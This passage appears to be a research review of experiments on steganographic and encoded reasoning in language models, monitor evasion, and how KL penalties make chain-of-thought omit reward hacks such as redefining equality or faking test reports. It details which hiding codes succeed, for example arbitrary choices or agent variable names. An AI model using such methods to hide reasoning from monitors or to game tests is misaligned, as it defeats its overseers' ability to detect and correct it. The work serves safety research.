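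Several findings point to this bottleneck, which researchers call an exploration problem. The model learned quickly and consistently when the prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Without such a hint, the reward in successful runs often stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply, as if the model had come across a code that worked. Mixing ready-made solutions into the training data sped up learning, and larger shares of them, up to 10%, sped it up more.

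The project's members had also made the search easier than it would normally be. They trained the model to solve the problem before applying any penalty, then expanded the forbidden list in stages. The penalty levelled off as forbidden strings accumulated, so that removing the last few brought a worthwhile gain. They added settings to keep the model's choices varied, because in earlier runs its output had become almost deterministic and exploration had stopped. They were surprised that learning could stall even when the model only had to replace a single "H" with any other letter.

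*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025) describes a harder test, which produced no useful coded language. The aim was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems through reasoning that did not look like mathematics or ordinary English. The prompt told the model that its reasoning could be strange. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how illegible the reasoning was, and training rewarded both illegibility and correct answers.

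When trained against a simple version of the rater, the model learned to write a long stretch of gibberish followed by a normal solution. The experimenter then told the rater to find the lines that looked most like mathematics and judge only those. The trick stopped working, and the model wrote gibberish that barely helped. After about 4,000 training steps and roughly a billion generated tokens, its accuracy with gibberish was still only slightly above that of a comparison model that answered without any reasoning, and the gap had not grown.

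Neither study provides much evidence about the largest models. A brief test of a 7-billion-parameter model in the coin-flip project showed no notable difference, but commercial training runs use far larger models and many more samples. One reader of the mathematics study predicted that its model was ten to a thousand times too small to develop useful but illegible reasoning.

Chance also helps explain why the coin-flip runs ended up with different letters. Sullivan and Koller likewise report that separate runs with the same starting model and data develop different language habits. They suggest that a second model trained on the same tasks might therefore be unable to monitor the first one's reasoning.

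### Why a substitute word falls short of steganography

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if the monitor doesn't detect it and the model needs the specific words to solve the problem. By this definition, replacing an asterisk with "times" can count as steganography, because the monitor is a text search that doesn't match synonyms. The definition is useful for studying one monitor, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a better monitor would miss.

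Schulz and colleagues don't count results like the multiplication answers as steganographic reasoning, because a person reading them would see the multiplication. Even the coin-flip code is easy to break, because the text is openly about coin flips and a reader can work out the right answer after each flip and see which letter appears there. In a comment on *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a reader points out that S and D might stand for "same" and "different", which the model might have detected if it had been the monitor.

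These substitutions also lack the key that the prisoners' code depends on. Once a warden learns that R means heads, he can read every later message that uses the same code. Even before working this out, he would become suspicious if he compared the text with the reference model's output, because the reference model would hardly ever write R there.

The KL divergence also has a different source, which is the policy's use of an unusual word rather than any hidden information it conveys. The reference model would have stated the side of the coin openly, so a reader who knows the code need not learn anything extra from the substituted letter.

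These substitutions can still mislead a developer who relies on a word list, because the count of forbidden words can fall to zero while the model reasons exactly as before. If the banned words described cheating on a test, their disappearance would not be evidence that the cheating had stopped.

### Which experiments used a KL penalty

Whether these results say anything about KL penalties depends on whether a penalty was active, and how strong it was.

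| Experiment | KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Image game (Lazaridou and colleagues) | One version with it and one without |
| Multiplication and coin flips (Skaf and colleagues) | Coefficient 0.001 |
| Names in stories (Skaf and colleagues) | Coefficient starting at 0.2 and adjusted automatically, with a small offset |
| Illegible mathematics (*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*) | Not stated |
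| Reflective phrases (*Mellum2 Technical Report*) | Coefficient 0 |
| Reinforcement learning by Schulz and colleagues | None |

Only the image game compares otherwise similar training with and without a KL term. The other experiments either had no KL penalty or included one in their general settings, so their results can show that a code emerged despite the penalty but not how much the penalty held it back.

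At a coefficient of 0.001, the KL penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. Suppose a coin-flip answer contains six forbidden words, and the reference model would write the substitute letter once in a million times at each of them. Replacing all six adds at most 83 nats if the penalty is summed over the text, which lowers the reward by at most 0.083 points. Leaving them in would lose 0.36 points to the word filter. On these assumptions, substitution would increase the total reward at any coefficient up to about 0.004. The true limit is likely to be higher, because the reference model would give the substitute letter a higher probability once the answer already contained a few.

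Repeating the coin-flip task with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would be informative. If the code disappeared at the higher values even when the prompt suggested it, the cause would be the penalty and not a failure to explore.

The KL penalty in the story task was much stronger, at least initially. The filter deducted one point for each token of a forbidden name. At a KL coefficient of 0.2, avoiding a one-point deduction offsets 5 nats of divergence, so a one-token stand-in is worth using if the starting model would have written it there at least once in about 150 times. A nickname or an initial could plausibly be that likely, but an arbitrary code word usually wouldn't be. This may be one reason the model used so many recognisable stand-ins. The coefficient can't be the whole explanation, because the model also wrote nonsense syllables, and the multiplication model chose recognisable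 substitutes under a far weaker penalty.

The offset in the story task was a bonus of 0.022 points per token. Skaf and colleagues added it because the model's reasoning often collapsed during training, and a KL penalty tends to favour short answers. The bonus was the same whichever word the model wrote, so it rewarded longer reasoning without favouring a stand-in over the original name.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training on correct answers alone places no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. They measure drift as the KL divergence between the two, with human language as the first argument, as in Cachin's definition. For any starting model, there are possible training runs in which the reward never falls and the drift grows arbitrarily large, because the reward depends only on the answer and the chain of thought is free to change. The proof does not show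 that an ordinary training run would produce such drift.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The highest reward goes to a model that is completely certain of the most likely answer, and that certainty alone makes the divergence from human language infinite. This drift needn't make the reasoning harder to monitor because, as they acknowledge, the change can be entirely in the answers. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a practical level of performance requires.

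Their model of training has no KL penalty. If one were added with coefficient β and summed over the whole text, and rewards lay between 0 and 1, the optimal policy could make a text at most e^(1/β) times less probable than the reference model does. Its drift from the reference model, measured in Sullivan and Koller's direction, would therefore be at most 1/β nats. That limit is 5 nats for a whole text when β is 0.2, but 1,000 nats when β is 0.001, which is enough to allow almost any change of wording.

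## Whether models can reason inside innocent-looking text

Most of the models in the previous section changed their wording while still reasoning about the subject. A model that calculates inside text about something else is a greater threat to monitoring. A model produces each token in one forward pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take in that pass. Roger and Greenblatt point out that if the model could store hidden results in its text and read them back, the limit would become the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens.

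### A code taught to GPT-3.5

Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model could learn to use one hidden reasoning step. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo the code described earlier, in which each of 18 opening sentences stands for a US election year. Each prompt contained a political question and a short biography of the user, which gave their birth year and said whether they liked the president elected when they reached a certain age. To agree with the user, the model had to work out the election year, recall who won and infer whether the user was liberal or conservative.

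Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 2,000 examples each. A copy that answered directly agreed with the user 54% of the time, barely above chance. Copies that first wrote the opening sentence that stood for the election year agreed 80% of the time, although nothing in the text mentioned an election. As a control, they trained another copy to begin with one of the 18 sentences at random. It did no better than the copy that answered directly, so the gain came from the code rather than the extra words.

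The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model didn't learn to use the code accurately. Even the successful runs show only a simple form of hidden reasoning. The researchers supplied the code and thousands of worked examples, and the model had to hide only one value. It also had a whole sentence to hide it in that contributed almost nothing to the visible answer.

Roger and Greenblatt doubted that the models of the time hid their reasoning without such help. In earlier tests, rewording a model's chain of thought had little effect on its answers to mathematics and logic problems, and examples of hidden reasoning are very rare in training data. They expected hidden reasoning to become more likely as models improved.

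### Four jobs in one forward pass

A longer hidden calculation is harder because the model has to keep updating the hidden value while it writes. For example, it might track whether a running total is even or odd while writing an answer about a train. In one forward pass, it must read the last hidden value from its own text, update it with the next input, encode the result and choose a word that fits the answer.

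Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combination of tasks makes steganographic reasoning difficult, since each of the two related behaviours requires only some of them.

| Behaviour | Read the last hidden value | Compute the next | Encode it | Continue the cover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

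They offer this as a hypothesis and did not design their experiments to test it. The experiments measure how much harder the last row is for models than the other two rows.

### Testing the three behaviours

In the steganographic reasoning tests, Schulz and colleagues gave each model a visible task, such as a mathematics question, and a hidden task in which a value changed at every step. In one hidden task, the model kept a running total but recorded only its remainder after division by two or three. In the other, a shell game, the model followed a ball under one of five cups through a series of moves. A language model can in principle compute a running total in parallel, without writing anything down, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory it can't track a long enough shell game this way.

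The model had to record each new value in its visible answer, usually through formatting, and give the final value on a separate last line. For messaging, the prompt supplied the values, so the model had nothing to calculate. For encoded reasoning, there was no visible task, and the model wrote its intermediate values as a string of code words. The researchers switched off the chain of thought and studied the model's answers because models have limited control over how they write their chain of thought, which could have caused failures unrelated to the skill being tested.

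The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each text from 1 to 10 for content that didn't seem to serve the visible task. It saw neither the last line nor a description of the code. In an accuracy check, it gave 3 or less to 94–99% of ordinary answers from the datasets, but to no more than 15% of answers with conspicuous insertions. A low score means only that the text looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the code. According to Schulz and colleagues, a monitor given a description of the formatting codes could decode them directly.

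The main measure, encoding accuracy, is the share of hidden values that someone who knows the code can recover. A high score doesn't prove that the model reasoned through the text, since it might have worked out the values internally and then written them down. So the researchers also checked whether the model's final answers were better than those it gave without writing any steps.

### Prompting and reinforcement learning

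Schulz and colleagues first gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of each code and worked examples. Several models could pass messages using the codes. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, encoded 87% of given values correctly in text with an average suspicion score of 1.2. In the reasoning tests, however, essentially no combination of model and code was both accurate and inconspicuous. The models typically encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance, which suggests that they calculated the first few internally and then hid them, as they would hide a message.

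On the shell game, no model gave better final answers with steganographic reasoning than with no written steps. But GPT-5.5 gave better answers with encoded reasoning, so written steps could help it when it didn't have to disguise them. Providing up to five worked examples made no difference to its steganographic reasoning.

The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to track whether a running total was even or odd. The reward rose with encoding accuracy. It also fell with the monitor's suspicion, except in the runs on encoded reasoning with the supplied code, which had no monitor. In a second set of runs, the model designed its own code.

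| Behaviour | Encoding accuracy with a supplied code, five hidden values | Encoding accuracy with the model's own code, ten hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Nearly perfect almost at once | 98% within 100 training steps |
| Steganographic messaging | Nearly perfect after about 100 training steps | 99% within 140 training steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% after 760 training steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |

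Guessing would give 50%, and a model that always got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%, so the 69% is less impressive than it looks. The trained model always encoded the first value correctly but was close to chance from the third onwards. Pressure to look innocent can't explain the failure, since messaging faced the same monitor.

### Supervised training

Schulz and colleagues wanted to remove the exploration problem that hampers reinforcement learning, so they fine-tuned six models (30 billion to 975 billion parameters) on answers in which a program had already encoded the right values. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy or, for models that never reached it, the length of the run and the final accuracy.

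| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
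| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Random guessing is right 33% of the time on the running total and 20% on the shell game. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations, and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging did. Encoded reasoning needed no more than 200 steps in any of them. Two of the failures, including the one with Inkling, the largest model, are weak evidence because the researchers stopped those runs at only twice the messaging budget.

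The ability can also appear suddenly. Qwen never encoded all nine values of a sequence correctly in its first 4,300 steps on the running total, and it did so less than 10% of the time until about step 9,500. Its success rate then passed 90% within about 900 steps. Accuracy on individual values had been rising slowly all along, so an evaluator who counted only complete sequences would have had little warning.

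### A cover full of arbitrary choices

The results were very different for the packing problem at the start of this report, in which the model records a hidden value by including or omitting the first item in each selection.

After seeing eight worked examples, GPT-5.5 encoded all 24 hidden values correctly. It also gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written steps. The other eight models in this test, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track of the values before the end. However, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's encoding accuracy from chance to 100% within about 20 training steps.

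Ordinary training would not reward a model for each correct hidden value, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward that depended only on the final value and the monitor's suspicion. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed close to chance for all 40 training steps. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was giving correct final answers by step 30, and its hidden intermediate values became correct too, even though the reward did not depend on them.

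The larger model learned from the final reward to use the code for its calculation, but it didn't invent the code, which the prompt described. Its text was also fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, though the score had fallen to about 4 when training stopped and was still falling.

Schulz and colleagues' explanation is that the packing problem removes one of the four jobs. Any selection of items is acceptable, so the model has no visible work to do where it hides a value. Such free choices also have high entropy. The places where a model can most easily hide information may therefore also be where the text has the most room for it.

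People rarely ask chatbots to pack bags at random, but other kinds of text also contain many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues single out the records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing software. For example, the names an agent gives to variables in its code often don't affect how the program runs.

### The missing KL penalty

Schulz and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs. Their supervised runs, like Roger and Greenblatt's, had no reward to subtract one from. A KL penalty therefore can't explain why models failed to learn steganographic reasoning, and the successful runs don't show that a model would learn it under a penalty.

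We can estimate how strong a KL penalty would have to be to cancel the reward for encoding hidden values in the packing problem. Suppose the starting model includes the first item in half its selections, whatever the hidden value is. Encoding nine values perfectly then adds 9 × ln 2, or 6.2 nats, to the KL divergence. In the run that rewarded every hidden value, going from guesses to perfect encoding raises the reward by about half a point if the text looks innocent. A penalty summed over the whole text would cancel that gain only if its coefficient β were about 0.08 or higher. With β at 0.001, the value in Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip runs, the penalty would lower the reward by only 0.006 points.

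The reference model in such a run would normally receive the same prompt as the policy, including the description of the code. If that model already followed the code to some extent, the added divergence would be even smaller.

### Checking that a model reads its own code

A model might hide correct values in its text without using them. To test for this, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value in a model's text and let the model continue from there. Suppose a running total goes odd, even, even, odd, and the researchers change the second value to odd. The model will continue with odd, even if it relies on its text, but with the original even, odd if it tracks the total internally.

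In the two reinforcement-learning runs that succeeded on the packing problem, the models carried the error forward in 84% and 71% of later values. In the supervised Qwen model, only 2.5% of later values followed an error in the first value, but 45% followed an error in the fourth and 80% to 95% followed errors after that. The model could apparently recalculate about three or four steps internally but needed the text for anything longer. The failed runs broke down at about the same point.

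The successful models relied on their text to different degrees. When an error was inserted into the running total, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the true values more often (43%) than it followed the error (28%). Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive, partly because an inserted error puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Better final answers can also be misleading evidence of hidden reasoning. Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a hidden tracking task when told to use a subtle code, answering 75.6% correctly instead of 72.1%. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for the code explained the hidden task a second time, but the comparison prompt did not.

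Once the comparison prompt included the same explanation, one of the two codes gave no advantage in any model. The other still helped two models, by 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points in a larger test. But neither of these models encoded the hidden values better than chance, and texts that happened to contain more correct values were no more likely to end in a correct answer. The improvement therefore came from something in the instructions rather than from hidden reasoning.

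### How far the results extend

These experiments made the task easier than it would be for a deployed model. The researchers told the models to hide their reasoning, and in most tests also gave them a code and rewarded each correct value. The hidden calculations were far simpler than, for example, a plan to copy the model's files to an outside computer. A model that fails under these conditions is less likely to succeed by accident.

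The formatting codes may also have made the task harder by being unusually awkward for a language model to use. Some other code might be as easy as the packing one but work in any text. The tests in which the model designed its own code reduce this concern but don't eliminate it.

A more serious gap is that Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models, the most capable ones available, only by prompting. They used reinforcement learning only on open models, mostly the 35-billion-parameter one. On the packing problem, GPT-5.5 succeeded under prompting where other models failed, and the 397-billion-parameter model did so under the final-answer reward. The results are therefore more reassuring about small models than about the next large one. Schulz and colleagues say they would welcome it if the major laboratories tested their own models with the same training methods.

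### Hidden text compared with full stops

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used a different control to test whether prompted models could reason in disguised text. Writing any text before an answer gives a model additional forward passes, which might help even if the text carries no hidden values. Karpov therefore compared disguised reasoning with a condition in which the model wrote 400 meaningless "filler tokens", in this case full stops, before answering. If disguised text helps no more than full stops do, there is no reason to think the hidden values help.

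Karpov tested whether three Claude models and two GPT models could solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes while hiding their reasoning in a letter-based code inside answers to unrelated questions. For each model, he chose problems that it could solve when reasoning openly but not when answering immediately. A disguised answer counted as a success only if it was correct, a monitor missed it, and the model failed the same problem both when answering immediately and when using filler tokens. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and task, and zero for most.

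Karpov also counted the problems on which only one of the two methods worked. For Claude Opus 4.6, only filler tokens worked on 128 problems, and only disguised reasoning worked on none. The counts were closest for GPT-5.4-mini, at 14 to 11. The comparison somewhat favours filler tokens, because disguised answers also had to get past the monitor. Even so, there is no sign that the code helped.

In a separate messaging test, 34 models had to hide a given sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits in total, but only 12% when it had 50. When every number was a single digit, it encoded all the eight-digit sequences correctly. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no hint about the code, detected only about 1% of Opus 4.5's messages made of single-digit numbers.

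Models seem to be getting better at messaging with each generation. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is harder to judge in the newer GPT-5 models, which often refused the task.

Karpov's results agree with those of Schulz and colleagues for ordinary prose. They don't conflict with GPT-5.5's success on the packing problem, because he didn't test a cover made of arbitrary choices. He also used only prompting, so his results can't show what a model might learn in training.

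### Reasoning in cipher

A model might also avoid a monitor by reasoning in cipher, without trying to look innocent. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers while solving mathematics problems. The ciphers included encrypted, translated and compressed text. Models could reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Even frontier models struggled with less common ciphers, and a model's accuracy could fall sharply in a cipher it could translate accurately into English.

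This doesn't necessarily contradict Schulz and colleagues' finding that models learn encoded reasoning easily, because the tasks were very different. Their models only had to replace a handful of possible values with fixed code words, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem in cipher must express every quantity and step in an unfamiliar form.

Guo and colleagues also found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their original training text, and that further fine-tuning improved this reasoning only slowly. Both findings suggest that a model would have difficulty inventing a private language rich enough for general reasoning, but they are less relevant to a short code for a few values.

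### A paraphrase test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The experiments so far test whether models can learn to hide reasoning when people encourage them to. In 2025, Roger tested whether ordinary training had already produced hidden reasoning. Karpov cites the test as weak evidence against it. Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought about mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the model before its reasoning training) on the originals and another on the paraphrases.

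If the original wording contained hidden steps that the reasoning needed, paraphrasing should have removed some of them and made the second copy less accurate, but the two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 mathematics answers. Copies that Roger trained to leave the reasoning blank, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the text of the reasoning mattered.

Paraphrasing may not break every code. For example, a code based on where lists appear would survive if the paraphraser only turned numbered lists into bulleted ones. In the discussion that followed, Roger estimated, without measuring it, that the paraphrases had broken at least a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning. If he is right, hidden reasoning in the wording could account for at most about 7 of the more than 50 percentage points of accuracy that the chain of thought added.

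The test would also miss a code based on meaning, because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning. In the packing code, for example, a faithful paraphrase of "the first item goes in the bag" still means that the item goes in the bag, so the hidden value survives. Roger acknowledged this gap but guessed that models of the time did no more hidden reasoning through meaning than through wording.

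### What is known of deployed models

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. OpenAI, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI says this suggests that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can do such tasks internally, without hiding any steps in its text.

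Even so, Astra's system card (the safety document released with the model) describes "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card uses "monitorability" to mean how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage reproduced in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. A model can leave that information out without hiding it in code. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, but says its evidence for this comes largely from such adversarial tests.

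The second-hand evidence on Anthropic's models is more limited. The blog post *Steganography and the Internal Monologue* reports that Anthropic paraphrased the reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and saw no drop in performance. Like the Claude 3.7 test, this result would be evidence against codes in the wording but not against codes in the meaning.

Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons why no production model has been caught reasoning this way. Current training may put little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models may have too little control over it, or the skill may be hard to learn. The first depends on developers' choices. For example, Anthropic (2025) states in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought.

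The second reason may be weakening. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of how well models can control their chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 60.9% for Astra. Following instructions about how to write one's reasoning is much easier than doing a calculation inside innocent-looking text, so the figure isn't evidence of steganographic reasoning. But it means that limited control is a weaker safeguard for Astra than for earlier models.

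The third reason depends on how much a model can do in one forward pass, which varies with its design. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through some of the same layers several times before producing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. If Schulz and colleagues' hypothesis is right, extra computation in each pass might make it easier to do all four jobs at once. It might equally reduce the need to hide steps in the text, because the model could do more of its reasoning internally. None of the experiments above trained a looped model to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

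## What a KL penalty did to visible reasoning in training

A KL penalty applies to everything a policy writes, including its visible reasoning. As calculated earlier, stating a thought that the reference model would almost never state adds a lot of divergence, which the policy can avoid by leaving the thought out. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found what looks like this effect in models that learned to cheat on programming tests.

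### Cheating with and without the penalty

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt to use open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment. In the original, models that learned to exploit flawed tests went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

The models wrote programs for competition problems so hard that honest attempts rarely succeeded, and software tested the programs. A program could cheat the tests by redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true, quitting with a success signal before the tests checked anything, or changing the test report to read "passed". In the main experiments, the prompt described these exploits and told the model not to use them. The model earned four points if its program passed, even through an exploit, and one point for reasoning inside the required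 tags.

Most of the models learned to cheat. Two runs of Olmo-7B, an open model, differed only in the KL penalty β. The model cheated at similar rates in both, but with β at 0.02 its reasoning was much more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem before it submitted an exploit. It did this even though the prompt required its reasoning to match its output. With so few runs, the researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

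They tested this in a June 2026 follow-up study by training the larger Olmo-3-32B with and without the penalty, using three random seeds and keeping everything else the same. A second language model acted as the monitor and flagged a mismatch if the policy cheated without mentioning it, or planned to cheat and then didn't. The penalty made mismatches more common with all three seeds.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-32B with only one seed. About 70% of its reasoning was already mismatched without the penalty, and nearly 100% was mismatched with it. They suspect that earlier training on correct solutions had made Qwen tend to write as if it were solving the problem.

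The monitor's accuracy matters because a chain of thought can refer to an exploit indirectly. One reader asked whether the researchers had compared the monitor's verdicts with human labels. A verdict can also depend on which text the monitor reads. OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS models had learned to write two chains of thought in a row, only one of which described the exploit.

### How a small penalty can remove a description

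The researchers currently hypothesize that the KL term suppresses the reasoning tokens that describe the exploit. At β = 0.02, the term made up only about 2% to 3% of the loss, but it could still have this effect if the reward did nothing to preserve those descriptions. That condition holds only if the model can carry out the exploit without first describing it.

Suppose, for example, that a model writes eight answers to a problem and four of them pass. The training algorithm compares each answer with the group average, so every token in a passing answer gets a push of +1 and every token in a failing answer gets −1. The KL term adds a push of β·(ρ − 1) under the formula in *iGRPO* (2026), which uses the standard estimate. Here ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. For a token that the reference model would almost never write, ρ is close to zero, so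 the KL push is about −β, here −0.02.

| Which answers announce the exploit | Total push from the reward | Total push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All four that pass and none that fail | +4 | −0.08 |
| Two that pass and two that fail | 0 | −0.08 |

If announcing the exploit helps the model carry it out, the reward easily outweighs the penalty. If it makes no difference, the rewards cancel out and the penalty is the only steady pressure on those words. Over many updates, the reasoning drifts back towards discussing the problem, as the reference model does.

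The researchers therefore expect a model to keep describing an exploit that it can find only by reasoning in writing. Without a KL penalty, they expect the reasoning to stay honest by default, though it might drift because nothing constrains it.

The measurements fit this account. When the reasoning didn't match the action, the KL divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower relative to that on the code, so the policy had moved away from the reference model mainly in the program it submitted.

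The researchers also tried applying the penalty only to the code. This roughly halved the mismatch rate, as we'd expect if the penalty on the reasoning had been suppressing the descriptions. But about half the reasoning still didn't match, so this suppression can't be the whole explanation.

### The optimal policy might not stay silent

The formula for the optimal policy seems to contradict the result. It implies that two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If nine in ten of the reference model's exploits come with an announcement, nine in ten of the optimal policy's exploits should too, for any β.

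Suppose the reference model announces an exploit in one answer in 1,000, and then carries it out 90% of the time. After ordinary reasoning, it writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers. Announcing the exploit and then writing it adds 7.0 nats, 6.9 of them from the announcement, while writing it unannounced adds 9.2 nats, nearly all of them in the code. A penalty on the whole text is therefore smaller with the announcement, which makes the exploit much less surprising.

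The standard GRPO penalty works token by token and gives the announcement no credit for this. It discourages the announcement because those words are rare, and it penalises the code separately. This could explain why training removed descriptions that an optimal policy would keep. Alternatively, the reference model, which rarely cheated, may usually have done so silently. Golechha and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they could do so by counting the announcements in a large sample of the reference model's own exploits and by repeating the training with a whole-text penalty.

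Because of the same detail, the researchers' description of the penalty as an "implicit reward" on the chain of thought is only partly accurate. For a fixed policy, the KL term has the same average value as a small reward or deduction at each token. But the standard estimate of that term has a biased gradient when placed in the loss. When Shah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with β at 0.1, the versions with unbiased gradients always scored higher. The penalty therefore pushes in the same direction as a reward would, but its exact effect differs.

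### Other explanations for the mismatch

Golechha and colleagues considered three other explanations.

The first explanation is that the starting model already has a strong tendency to reason as if it were solving the problem. This probably explains much of Qwen's 70%, but it doesn't explain the result for Olmo-3-32B, which described its exploits when trained without the penalty.

The second is memorisation. With only three exploits to learn, a model might come to produce one automatically, with or without a KL penalty. The researchers reject this as the main cause because Olmo-3-32B still described its exploits without the penalty. However, their own explanation also requires the model to be able to produce an exploit without written reasoning, and memorisation is an easy way for it to learn to do so. Memorisation may make the description unnecessary, and the penalty may then remove it.

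The third is that the model works out the exploit internally each time. The researchers expected a model that did this to misbehave more widely than one that had memorised a trick, but the models with mismatched reasoning didn't misbehave more widely. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers acknowledge that the two possibilities are hard to tell apart. A more direct test would be whether the model still finds exploits without describing them when they are new and it couldn't have memorised them.

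The March experiments also suggest that mismatches can arise without any KL penalty. In one set of runs, the models had been trained on synthetic documents about the exploits and were also given descriptions of them in the prompt. Olmo-32B cheated in these runs without any mention of it, although the training pipeline fixed β at zero. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a search for hacking-related words, which could miss an indirect description.

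Reasoning can also become less faithful during reinforcement learning for other reasons. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the reasoning of models that handle both images and text often became less faithful as training for accuracy continued. A decline during a single run therefore can't be attributed to a KL penalty. Comparing otherwise identical Olmo runs gives much better evidence of the penalty's effect.

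### Omission and its side effects

The models in these experiments left information out of their reasoning, and there is no sign that they hid that information in the reasoning text. Hiding it would have increased the KL divergence on the reasoning tokens, but the researchers found that this divergence was lower when the reasoning was unfaithful.

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss the exploit in either case. But omission is far easier to learn than the steganographic reasoning described in the previous section, because the model doesn't have to calculate anything inside innocent-looking text. And a monitor that reads the submitted code could still find the exploit.

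Passing the tests earned four points, and deducting half a point for each mismatch made nearly all of the reasoning faithful, even with the KL penalty in place. But the judge that decided the deductions was also the monitor that measured the result, so the model might partly have learned what satisfied that judge. The researchers also say they are unsure what side effects such training could have.

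The models with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on misalignment tests, such as whether a model will frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor. This was true both of models trained without the KL penalty and of those trained with the penalty and the extra deduction, so the lack of a penalty can't be the only cause. The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly states its intention to cheat may absorb the misbehaviour more deeply, while one that cheats silently may only memorise a trick.

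There are reasons to be cautious about the threefold difference. In the March experiments, the penalty also made Olmo-7B's reasoning less faithful, but the model's misalignment scores were almost equal: 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. Golechha and colleagues also warned that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly about its goals, so some of the difference could come from the tests.

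### When rewards on reasoning conflict with rewards on outcomes

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (Google DeepMind, 2026) propose a way to predict when training will make a chain of thought less informative. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text. The output reward affects the calculations the model must do, while the reasoning reward affects the words it writes. They then ask whether text that scores well on the reasoning reward can truthfully describe the calculations needed for the output reward.

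| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The model earns reward for cheating on a test and loses reward for mentioning it | Gets worse |
| Orthogonal | The model must write its reasoning in capital letters | No change |
| Aligned | The model earns reward for sound reasoning steps, which also improve its answer | May improve |

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, in which models either inserted a hidden weakness into code or tracked a series of coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards conflicted but stayed effective otherwise.

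A reward can conflict with readable reasoning even if it doesn't depend on what the reasoning is about. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations so short that a reader could no longer understand them.

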